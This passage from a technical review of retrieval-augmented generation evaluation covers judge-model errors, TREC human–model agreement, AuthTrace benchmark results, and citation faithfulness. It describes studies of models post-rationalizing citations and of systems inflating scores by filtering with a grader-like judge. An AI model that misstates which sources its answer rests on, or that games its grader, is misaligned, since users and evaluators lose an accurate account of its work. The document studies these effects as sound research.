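When *p* is small, almost every passage is non-supporting, so even a low *f* produces many false acceptances. With *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05:

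| True precision | Correct acceptances | Wrong acceptances | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| 80% | 72% | 1% | 73% |

In the first row, nearly three quarters of the passages the judge accepts should have been rejected. The tenfold difference between the first two packs shrinks to a little over threefold.

The 11.6% disagreement rate is large relative to AuthTrace's precision scores, which run from about 2% to 20%. If that rate applied to a system with a measured precision of 15%, the annotator's figure could be anywhere from 3.4%, if the judge was too lenient, to 26.6%, if it was too strict. For a measured recall of 88%, the 8.8% disagreement rate gives a range of about 79% to 97%, which is much narrower relative to the score.

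The judge's published error rate of 11.6% can't have applied equally to supporting and non-supporting passages for every system. If the judge had accepted 11.6% of non-supporting passages, no system could have scored far below that, but one scored 2.1%. The judge must have rejected nearly all the non-supporting passages in that system's packs. The published rate combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so nobody can use it to correct the scores.

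With separate rates, the correction is simple:

*p* = (measured precision − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Estimating *s* requires many supporting passages. If the true precision is 2%, a random sample of 1,000 passages would contain only about 20 supporting ones, so it is better to sample the accepted and rejected passages separately and weight the results.

### Judge models at TREC

The largest comparisons of judge models with trained people come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers answers with citations from 45 submissions on 36 topics. NIST assessors and GPT-4o each judged whether the first passage cited for a sentence supported it fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Weighted precision is the total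 points divided by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall is the total divided by the number of sentences. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one sentence without a citation has a precision of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and a recall of 1.5/3 = 0.5.

On 22 topics, the assessors labeled without seeing GPT-4o's labels and matched them in 56% of 6,742 cases. Based on the label counts, about 34% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa is only about 0.33. On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement was 72%. The topics differed, but part of the increase probably came from assessors deferring to GPT-4o. AuthTrace's annotator also saw the judge's decisions first, so its agreement rates of 91.2% and 88.4% may be too high.

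Despite the weak agreement on single sentences, the two sets of labels produced similar rankings of the submissions. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.79. Errors on individual sentences partly cancel out over a whole submission, and a judge that overrates every submission equally doesn't change their order. When Wu and colleagues graded answers with two judge models, one gave scores 10.5 points higher on average, but both ranked the systems in the same order.

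When a model and a human assessor disagree, the model isn't always wrong. Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed. In the cases labeled from scratch, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. These results weaken the case for treating human labels as the truth, but they come from one person, who was more lenient than both GPT-4o and the assessors.

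GPT-4o's errors are a particular problem for evidence precision because it sometimes labeled passages "partial support" when they shared the sentence's theme but supported none of it.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer evaluation with longer questions. It grades answers against nuggets, which are short statements of information drawn from relevant documents, and labels the indispensable ones vital. The main score, strict vital recall, is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. In an example about sport and society, an answer fully supports one of three vital nuggets and partly supports the other two, so it scores 1/3.

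The track uses three levels of human involvement for nuggets. At the first, models write the nuggets and check the answers against them. At the second, people edit the nuggets before a model checks the answers. At the third, people do both the editing and the checking. Editing lets a person remove a bad nugget or change its importance without reading the whole collection, but models write the starting list.

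For retrieval, the 2025 track compared human relevance labels with those from a group of models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 22 questions. The rankings of whole submissions again agreed closely, but scores on single questions varied much more. Both sets of labels put the same two submissions on top, but the submission ranked fourth using human labels was eighth using the models' labels.

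### The case against replacing people

Saha and colleagues conclude that models can greatly reduce the work of human assessors but can't replace them. In their test collection, people had highlighted the relevant text in Wikipedia articles, so the researchers could check whether a model accepted an article for the right reason. In the 2009 part, Llama 3.1 8B recognised 90% of the relevant articles but also accepted 70% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highest. GPT-4.1-mini recognised 61% and wrongly accepted 22%.

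If these rates held for a set of articles with a true precision of 20%, the formula above would give a measured precision of 74% with Llama as the judge and 30% with GPT-4.1-mini. Switching judges would change the score far more than most improvements to a retriever would.

Model and human highlights matched less well than the article labels might suggest. In GPT-4.1-mini's most precise run on the 2009 articles, about 62% of the text it highlighted had also been highlighted by people, and it found about 72% of the text they had highlighted. It did worse when the relevant text was scattered through an article. Two people would not highlight identical text either, and all the models tested were small, so these figures aren't an upper limit on how well current judges can do.

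Saha and colleagues also cite a study in which τ fell to about 0.51 when calculated for only the best 20 systems. A judge that can tell good systems from bad ones may therefore be unable to tell two good ones apart, which is the comparison developers usually need.

Judge scores can also mislead when a system uses a judge model to choose its own output. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes systems that used a model to filter out citations that did not seem to support the answer. In one TREC task with an automatic grader, filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, graded by people, versions of the approach scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed, but the researchers attribute the near-perfect scores partly to circularity, because the filter and the grader were doing much the same thing.

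### Scorers that fail on a new dataset

Many evaluations use cheaper automatic scorers instead of a prompted judge model. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested how well eight of them identify whether an answer is supported by its cited evidence, using 1,610 human labels from four datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer rates a random supported answer above a random unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance.

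| Scorer | Short claims (AttributedQA) | Long answers (LFQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.904 | 0.531 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word vectors) | 0.692 | 0.909 |
| MiniCheck (trained to check support) | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Shared words | 0.634 | 0.802 |

The entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, was the best of the eight scorers on short claims and close to useless on the long answers. The same model was the best scorer on another set of long answers, so length alone doesn't explain the failure. No scorer was within the margin of error of the best on all four datasets.

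On a new dataset, choosing the scorer with the best average on the other datasets worked less well than always using MiniCheck. The chosen scorer fell short of the best available one by 0.172 on average, compared with 0.044 for MiniCheck. Ding and colleagues studied decisions on single answers, so their results don't contradict the stable rankings of whole systems at TREC.

A prompted judge model did not collapse on the long answers, but it was not the best scorer on every dataset, cost about 100 times as much, and could give different verdicts on the same input. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend checking any scorer, including a judge model, against human labels from the dataset where it will be used.

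## Do higher evidence recall and precision lead to better answers?

Developers measure recall and precision hoping that improving them will improve the answers. Wu and colleagues' experiments on their AuthTrace test set are well suited to checking this because they compare five retrieval systems on the same questions with the same reader. Answers improved with recall, while the effect of precision depended on the question and probably on the reader. In several other experiments, answers got worse even though coverage rose or was already complete.

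### AuthTrace's design and results

The collection contains 860 non-fiction works by Lu Xun, Zhou Zuoren, Zhu Ziqing, Xiao Hong and Yu Dafu, about two million Chinese characters in total. Each question concerns one author, and the systems search only that author's works. Of the 2,099 questions, 1,285 need one document, 552 need two, and 262 need three or more. One question that needs a single document asks which three books from a second-hand shop in Hangzhou influenced the author most. Another, which needs five, asks for a comparison of submissive and rebellious figures in Lu Xun's essays.

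Each retrieval system passes its top ten items to the reader, GLM-5.1, and a judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, scores the pack and the answer. These are the results over all questions, out of 100:

| Condition | What the reader receives | Correctness | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing but the question and the author's name | 10.7 | – | – |
| Long prompt | Up to 150,000 characters of the author's works | 27.9 | – | – |
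| Mem0 | Compressed notes made from passages | 52.8 | 65.4 | 20.2 |
| EverMemOS | Records organised by event | 53.3 | 76.4 | 5.2 |
| Flat RAG | Passages of 300 characters, by dense retrieval | 59.9 | 74.1 | 12.7 |
| LLM-Wiki | Parts of wiki pages organised by theme | 67.5 | 88.7 | 15.7 |
| HippoRAG2 | Complete articles, found through a knowledge graph | 69.1 | 88.3 | 2.1 |
| Oracle | The gold quotes only | 77.4 | 100 | 100 |

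(Wu and colleagues also built LLM-Wiki.)

The precision scores largely reflect how much text each system returns. Ten average-length articles contain about 23,000 characters, compared with 3,000 for ten Flat RAG passages. The researchers divided every pack into segments of about 120 characters before scoring precision, so a HippoRAG2 pack might have 190 segments. If four of them supported the answer, precision would be 2.1%.

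The long prompt's low score is weak evidence against long prompts. The researchers added works in alphabetical order until they reached the limit of 150,000 characters, and only Xiao Hong's collection is shorter than that. For the other four authors, the prompt may often have lacked the evidence.

Fan-in makes a large difference:

| | Correctness, 1 document | 2 documents | 3 or more | Recall, 1 document | 2 documents | 3 or more |
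|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 6.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 | – | – | – |
| Mem0 | 65.0 | 35.8 | 28.5 | 83.5 | 41.4 | 25.7 |
| EverMemOS | 53.9 | 56.0 | 45.0 | 81.8 | 74.1 | 54.5 |
| Flat RAG | 72.8 | 43.0 | 32.7 | 91.0 | 54.9 | 31.9 |
| LLM-Wiki | 73.0 | 60.9 | 52.1 | 95.1 | 82.0 | 67.8 |
| HippoRAG2 | 78.6 | 58.9 | 44.1 | 95.1 | 83.0 | 65.4 |
| Oracle | 81.6 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

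Flat RAG finds 91% of the evidence for single-document questions but only 32% when the evidence is spread over three or more documents, and its correctness falls by 40 points. The oracle's correctness falls by about 12 points, so the multi-document questions are harder to answer even when the reader has all the evidence.

### What the correlations show

Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between recall and correctness, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 0.99. The correlation between precision and correctness is −0.39, with an interval that includes zero. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation.

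There are only 15 points behind each figure, one for each combination of system and fan-in group. Since high fan-in lowers both recall and correctness, it could produce a correlation between them even if recall had no effect on the answers. Calculating the correlations separately within each group removes most of this influence:

| Fan-in | Recall and correctness | Precision and correctness |
|---|---|---|
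| 1 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.995 | −0.68 |
| 3 or more | 0.96 | −0.69 |

The relation with recall remains, so fan-in does not fully account for it. But each of these figures is based on only five systems, so an observed correlation of 0.92 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to almost 1.

Precision here partly reflects how much a system discards, so the negative figures for precision do not mean that irrelevant text helps. Mem0 has the highest precision because it compresses passages into short notes, but this compression also loses evidence. HippoRAG2 returns whole articles, which lowers precision but preserves evidence.

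The correlation also describes averages, and single questions are much less predictable. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.31 between recall and F1 across individual HotpotQA questions. The reader was a small model that saw about 160 tokens selected from the search results, so some retrieved evidence never reached it. Counting only the gold documents represented in those tokens raised the correlation just to 0.33. Whether those tokens contained the answer text was a better predictor of F1, with a correlation of 0.50.

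When the top five results included all the gold documents, this selection step still lost the answer 27% of the time, although a minority of these apparent losses were paraphrases that the check missed. Average F1 was 0.61 when the answer was kept and 0.20 when it was lost. The search results would have had perfect recall in both groups.

Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels out much of this variation, which is one reason recall can predict which system is better even when it is a poor predictor of the outcome of a single question. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) found a positive relation at both levels for a different task, writing reports from many documents. They ran 15 combinations of retriever and reranker through several report-writing pipelines. When the search results covered more of the required information, the reports generally did too. The relation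 was weaker for pipelines that searched repeatedly, which could partly make up for a poor retriever by changing their queries.

### Retrieving more passages

Systems as different as Mem0 and HippoRAG2 differ in much more than recall. A better test changes one setting of one system. Wu and colleagues varied the number of passages that Flat RAG retrieved:

| Passages | Recall | Precision | Correctness |
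|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.2 | 20.8 | 54.8 |
| 10 | 74.1 | 12.7 | 59.9 |
| 15 | 76.7 | 9.9 | 61.4 |

Going from five passages to 15 increased the supporting text by roughly 40% and more than tripled the non-supporting text. Correctness still rose by 6.6 points, so for this reader the benefit of the added evidence outweighed the harm from the added noise.

Each extra point of recall came with about 0.7 more points of correctness. The overall scores of the five systems scatter around a line with the same slope, which suggests that recall accounts for much of the difference in their correctness. The main exception is EverMemOS, which has slightly higher recall than Flat RAG but scores 6.6 points lower on correctness.

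The first step added 6.9 points of recall and 5.1 of correctness, but the second added only 2.6 and 1.5. The test stopped at 15 passages, so it doesn't show whether or where correctness peaks. Recall and precision also changed together, so the test can't isolate the effect of precision.

Higher recall does not always help, either. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bala tried a selection method that increased the share of gold documents in the pack by 5.4 percentage points, but F1 did not improve. The extra documents mostly supplied linking facts, and the document with the answer was usually in the pack already.

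### When precision matters

HippoRAG2 and LLM-Wiki have similar recall but very different precision, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of precision. Wu and colleagues also gave the same packs to a second reader, GPT-4.1 mini, on a sample of 419 questions, about 50 of which needed three or more documents. GPT-4o mini judged the answers in that run.

| Fan-in and reader | System | Recall | Precision | Correctness |
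|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GLM-5.1 | HippoRAG2 | 95.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 |
| | LLM-Wiki | 95.1 | 15.9 | 73.0 |
| 3 or more, GLM-5.1 | HippoRAG2 | 65.4 | 4.7 | 44.1 |
| | LLM-Wiki | 67.8 | 12.5 | 52.1 |
| 3 or more, GPT-4.1 mini | HippoRAG2 | 70.4 | 5.2 | 56.7 |
| | LLM-Wiki | 70.6 | 13.9 | 68.1 |

On single-document questions, the pack with far more irrelevant text led to better answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rest of the article helps the reader interpret the gold passage. But the more precise pack scored 11.4 points higher when GPT-4.1 mini answered questions involving three or more documents. They conclude that precision matters more when the reader has to combine many documents or handles extra text less well.

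The order reversed even without a change of reader. With GLM-5.1, LLM-Wiki already led by 8 points on questions that needed three or more documents. Its recall on these questions was 2.4 points higher, but at 0.7 points of correctness per point of recall, that would explain less than 2 of the 8 points. Fan-in is therefore the better-supported explanation for this reversal.

Comparing HippoRAG2 with EverMemOS gives better evidence that the reader matters. On two-document questions, HippoRAG2 scored 58.9 and EverMemOS 56.0 with GLM-5.1 as the reader. With GPT-4.1 mini, EverMemOS led 72.1 to 62.6, even though HippoRAG2's packs had higher recall on these questions. The judge and the number of questions also changed, so the reader may not explain the whole difference.

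Even at equal recall, HippoRAG2 and LLM-Wiki tend to fail on different questions. On a question about which writer Lu Xun had sent a congratulatory telegram, HippoRAG2 found the original passage and the reader correctly answered Serafimovich, an obscure name in the collection. LLM-Wiki's page omitted the name, and the reader answered Romain Rolland. On the question comparing submissive and rebellious figures, LLM-Wiki ran 15 searches and covered six of the seven gold quotes, while HippoRAG2 reached only one of the five essays.

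LLM-Wiki's evidence is also shorter than whole articles and already grouped by theme, and either property could help a reader combine documents. To measure the effect of precision alone, a researcher could delete the non-supporting segments from HippoRAG2's packs and rerun the same reader.

### Are most failures due to missing evidence?

Wu and colleagues conclude that most failures come from missing evidence. Recall was below 50% for 86% of Flat RAG's answers that scored 0, 88% of Mem0's and 79% of HippoRAG2's. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common low recall was overall. If recall was also below 50% for 86% of all Flat RAG's answers, for example, low recall would be no more common among its failures than among its successes.

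Average recall rules this out. If a share *p* of the questions has recall below 1/2, average recall cannot be higher than *p*/2 + (1 − *p*), so

*p* ≤ 2 × (1 − average recall)

This limit also gives a minimum for how much more often the system failed on questions with low recall:

| | Low recall among failures | Low recall among all questions | Failure rate at low recall, relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
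| Flat RAG | 86% | At most 52% | At least 5.7 times |
| Mem0 | 88% | At most 69% | At least 3.3 times |
| HippoRAG2 | 79% | At most 23% | At least 12 times |

Low recall is therefore strongly associated with failure in all three systems. Better retrieval might not fix every one of these failures, however, because a question whose evidence is hard to find may also be hard to answer.

The definition of failure is also narrow. Only a score of 0 on the scale from 0 to 3 counts, but incomplete answers that score 1 or 2 lose points too. The oracle result shows roughly how many of the lost points perfect retrieval would recover:

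| | Points below 100 | Recovered with the gold evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 47.2 | 24.6 | 52% |
| EverMemOS | 46.7 | 24.1 | 52% |
| Flat RAG | 40.1 | 17.5 | 44% |
| LLM-Wiki | 32.5 | 9.9 | 30% |
| HippoRAG2 | 30.9 | 8.3 | 27% |

For the two best systems, more than two thirds of the lost points would remain. Missing evidence can explain most of the complete failures but less than half of the total loss. The remaining 22.6 points include losses from the reader's mistakes, errors in the labels and harsh grading.

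The oracle is also not a strict upper limit. It supplies only the gold quotes, and adding some surrounding text might raise the score. HippoRAG2 came within three points of the oracle on single-document questions by supplying complete articles.

### Partial evidence and confident errors

Average recall scores half the evidence as half as good as all of it, but an incomplete pack may make a wrong answer more likely. A reader given only the Orla product sheet can identify Haldry Marine as the pump's maker. It might then guess a year for the move, whereas with no evidence it would have declined to answer.

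In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) argues that this happens with questions that need several linked facts. Claude Sonnet first answered 160 three-fact questions from MuSiQue using ordinary retrieved passages. Lathkar then added one, two or all three of the facts to the prompt. A program estimated how confident each answer was, treating few hedges and many names as signs of confidence.

| Facts added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
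|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lathkar's score | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |

The score that rises at one fact measures how well confidence identifies questions labeled as wins for a knowledge-graph system over ordinary retrieval, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. Lathkar interprets the rise as an increase in confident wrong answers, followed by a decline as the evidence becomes complete, but the score does not count wrong answers. Lathkar also kept each question's label fixed while adding the facts, even if a new fact had made the answer correct.

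The rise of 0.043 is also about as large as the standard error of a single score with 160 questions. Claude Haiku's score peaked at two facts instead of one, and Llama 3.1 8B's score did not rise at one fact. The experiment makes it plausible that partial evidence turns refusals into errors, but it does not show how often this happens.

Joren and colleagues provide more direct evidence that retrieved text of any kind discourages refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Many of the additional answers were right, but when the context was insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined. These models date from 2024, and AuthTrace cannot show whether GLM-5.1 behaves the same way, because a refusal and a confident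 error both score 0.

For questions that need several facts, a developer who worries about wrong answers should therefore look at full coverage as well as average recall.

### Complete evidence in a longer pack

Once the retrieved passages include all the evidence, adding more can only lower precision. The harm to answers could come from passages that compete with the evidence or simply from the length of the prompt.

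Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, tried to tell these apart. They gave two small readers a gold passage and 19 others, all about 50 words long. In one condition, the others were the highest-ranked passages without the answer. In another, 15 of the 19 were passages from far down the ranking, so the prompt stayed about the same length but had fewer strong competitors. These are the exact-match scores:

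| Reader | Gold passage only | 19 strong competitors | 4 strong, 15 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

Replacing most of the strong competitors recovered 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost and 4.5 of the 29.5 that Qwen2.5 had lost, though the gain for Qwen2.5 was within the margin of error. Competition clearly caused some of Phi-2's loss. The rest may be due to length or to the four strong competitors that remained, since the first few can cause much of the loss.

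The loss can be large even for newer readers when the distractors resemble the evidence and the material is longer. In *UTILMEM*, Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026) asked models to write plans and summaries from a user's past conversations. They kept recall at 1 while adding conversations that shared keywords with the evidence but were about something else. At *k* = 40, the scores of three Qwen3 readers had fallen from 100 to between 47 and 57. Unrelated conversations did less harm. The researchers assign 100 to the answer written from the gold conversations alone and grade other answers against it, so the 100 is not an independent measure of quality.

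Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, went further and removed the distractors. "Perfect retrieval" in their title means that a model can recite the evidence in its prompt word for word, with no search involved. They put filler between the facts and the question in short mathematics, coding and general knowledge problems. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

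They then replaced the filler with blank space, and finally blocked the model from attending to the filler. In this last condition, the only difference from a short prompt was the distance between the evidence and the question. Even so, 30,000 blocked tokens lowered Llama's accuracy by about 20 to 50 percentage points across four tasks, and Mistral 7B's by 8 to 34.

Larger models were mostly less sensitive. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 points on three of the tasks and gained 6 on the fourth. A Claude Sonnet model lost about 5 or 6 points on three tasks but 68 on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers could not run the blocking test on these closed models.

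Length therefore matters more when the reader model receives whole documents than when it receives ten short passages, and more for a small model than for a strong one. It may also be possible to reduce the loss without changing the search. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from that copy in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method depends on accurate copying, because anything the model leaves out is missing from the second prompt.

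### Why answers can peak while coverage keeps rising

Deeper retrieval improved AuthTrace's answers, but Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that answers peaked at three passages. The test used 500 questions from SQuAD, each based on a single paragraph, and averaged the results over several passage lengths:

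| Passages retrieved | Right paragraph found | Answer in the pack | Exact match | F1 | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 0.426 | 470 |

Muthyam suggests that the extra text overloaded the reader, FLAN-T5-base, a small model released in 2022. Truncation, which Muthyam also mentions as a possible cause, may be a simpler explanation. The system cut off inputs at 512 tokens, and the prompt put the question after the passages, so in longer prompts the cut could have removed part of the question or the instructions.

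Truncation explains the detailed results better than gradual overload does. With passages of 140 tokens, exact match was 26.0% for four passages and 45.4% for five. Adding more distracting text should not have raised exact match by 19 points. This study is therefore good evidence that a pipeline can lose answers after retrieval, but weak evidence that five passages are too many for a reader.

A peak can also occur without any such fault. Let *C*, *a*₁ and *a*₀ again stand for the rate of full coverage, accuracy with full coverage and accuracy without it, and let the primed letters be their values after the pack grows. Then

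change in accuracy = (*C*′ − *C*)(*a*₁′ − *a*₀′) + *C*(*a*₁′ − *a*₁) + (1 − *C*)(*a*₀′ − *a*₀)

The first term is the gain from covering more questions. The second is the loss on questions that were already covered, where the reader now has more text to process. The third is the change on questions that were not covered before, which can be positive or negative.

Suppose ten more passages lower the reader's accuracy on complete packs from 90% to 85%, while its accuracy on incomplete packs stays at 25%. The result depends on how much coverage was left to gain:

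| | Much coverage to gain | Little coverage to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage, before and after | 50% → 65% | 95% → 97% |
| Gain from new coverage | 0.15 × 0.60 = 9.0 points | 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2 points |
| Loss on questions already covered | 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5 points | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.8 points |
| **Change in accuracy** | **+6.5 points** | **−3.6 points** |

Whether a larger pack improves answers can therefore depend on the retriever, even when the reader and distractors stay the same. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that answers were generally best with one or two documents when a strong retriever ranked them. With BM25, which more often ranked the right document lower, answers kept improving up to five documents.

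The best number of passages also varies across other tests, as one would expect if it depends on the retriever, the reader and the questions. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that results peaked at three passages in one scientific field and at five in another. In *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), five passages did better than three in 11 of 21 comparisons and worse in the other 10. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reports a score of 36.6 for one passage, 47.1 for five and 48.3 for 15. The difference between five and 15 was within the margin of error, so most of the benefit came from the first five.

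Fan-in, the number of documents a question draws on, mainly affects how much coverage additional passages can add. A good retriever often finds the evidence for a single-fact question in its first few passages, and further passages then add only noise. Questions that draw on several documents need more passages to cover, which may be why GPT-5 still improved when given far more than ten passages in the MultiHop-RAG pilot by Banerjee and colleagues.

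## Does a correct answer rest on the retrieved evidence?

Systems that retrieve better evidence usually give better answers, but this doesn't show that any particular answer came from the evidence. A model may have all the evidence in its prompt, answer from what it learned in training, and then attach a citation that happens to support the answer.

There are three separate things to check:

| Fact | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
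|---|---|---|
| The evidence was in the pack | Evidence recall or full coverage | Whether the reader used it |
| The answer cited the evidence | Compare the citations with the gold evidence, or test whether the cited text supports the answer | Whether the citation came after the answer was settled |
| The answer depended on the evidence | Remove or alter the evidence and run the reader again | Which source the reader used, if several contain the same fact |

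A reader can use a passage without citing it, and it can cite a passage it did not use.

### Citation recall and precision

Evidence recall and precision evaluate the retrieved passages, while citation recall and precision evaluate the references in the answer. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined the two citation measures for ALCE, a test of answers with citations. ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement and uses an entailment model to check whether the cited passages support it.

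citation recall = statements that their cited passages together support / all statements

citation precision = citations that count / all citations

A statement without a citation scores zero for recall. A citation counts toward precision if the cited passages fully support its statement and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the statement alone and the other cited passages can.

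Suppose a reader gives this three-sentence answer to the Orla question:

| Statement | Passages cited | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldry Marine makes the Orla. | Product sheet | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The Orla's maker moved its head office in 2014. | Product sheet, company history, Corvane news item | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| The move doubled its workforce. | Company history | No | 0 of 1 |

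Citation recall is 2/3 and citation precision is 3/5. In the second row, the Corvane item is irrelevant because the other two passages support the statement without it. The product sheet can't support the statement alone either, but it counts as relevant because nothing else connects Haldry Marine to the Orla.

The rule can go wrong when two passages supply the same part of the evidence. If the second statement cited the product sheet, the company history and the dealer's catalogue, which also names the maker, either the sheet or the catalogue could be removed without losing support for the statement, and neither would support it alone. Only the history would count, so precision would be 1/3 although all three passages are relevant. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow redundant citations because human writers often use them, but they acknowledge that their rule does not detect passages that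 support only part of a statement.

Neither score measures correctness. The statement "Corvane Pumps moved its head office in 2011", with the Corvane item as its source, scores 1 on both but does not answer the question. A system can also get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top passage and citing it, so ALCE reports correctness and fluency as well.

### Accurate citations added after the answer

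One of the ALCE experiments shows that a citation can be accurate even when the passage had no influence on the answer. ChatGPT answered ambiguous questions closed-book, and a retriever then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. These are the results next to those of ordinary retrieval, as percentages:

| ChatGPT in 2023 | Correct answers included | Citation recall | Citation precision |
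|---|---|---|---|
| Five retrieved passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| The same, choosing the best-cited of four answers | 40.2 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Closed-book, citations added later | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The closed-book model answered without the passages, yet they fully supported 26.7% of its statements. Citation quality and correctness can also change independently. Choosing the best-cited of four answers raised citation recall by 11 points but did not change correctness.

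In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that supports this. The citation is correct whether the model took the answer from the document or had already learned it in training and then looked for a match. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so checking the citation against the document cannot distinguish them.

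Researchers tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model trained to write answers with citations. They had it answer questions from Natural Questions, then took a short cited phrase from each answer, added it to the end of another document, and ran the model again. When the same phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it had been retrieved but not cited before, and 55% if it had already been cited for something else.

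In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

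They also repeated the run without the planted words as a control. With passages that the model had not cited before, the citation never moved in the control, so the planted words accounted for every change. The citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited all of these passages somewhere in its answer, because the researchers had selected them for being cited. The 79–90% that it cited anywhere in its answer after planting therefore doesn't show that planting caused the citations. When only citations for the planted claim counted, the rate was 11–20%. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, which makes their 55% harder to interpret.

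Neither experiment proves that the answers came from memory. After the planting, the passage contains words from the claim, so the model may cite it only because it was instructed to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves and did not check their cases by hand. The results do show that matching words can be enough for a model to cite a passage, even when a better source is available.

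Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. With search turned off and every model given the same five passages, none of the agents cited measurably more faithfully than the original Qwen model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more.

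### Removing or altering the cited passage

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues state the principle behind this test but did not run it. If the relevant information in a cited document is altered, a model that relied on it should either change its statement or reach the same statement from another source, such as a different document or its own memory.

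For the Orla question, a tester would run the reader once, then delete the company history or change its year to 2016, and run the reader again:

| Change to the company history | New answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | No answer, or another year | The first answer probably depended on it |
| Deleted | 2014 | The reader can get the year elsewhere, but may have used the history the first time |
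| 2014 changed to 2016 | 2016 | The reader takes the year from the history |
| 2014 changed to 2016 | 2014 | The reader has another source, or preferred its own knowledge to the text |

The tester also needs a control, such as deleting an uncited news item of similar length, because any change to a prompt can alter the output. Repeating the original run shows how often the answer changes by chance.

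A changed answer after a passage is removed or altered is much stronger evidence that the reader relied on the passage than an unchanged answer is that it didn't. When Sharma and colleagues removed single gold quotes about fictional company policies, the reader still answered correctly about half the time. It could not have learned those policies in training, so it must have used the remaining text or guessed well. To test whether an answer depends on a fact, and not just on one passage containing it, the tester has to alter every copy of the fact at once.

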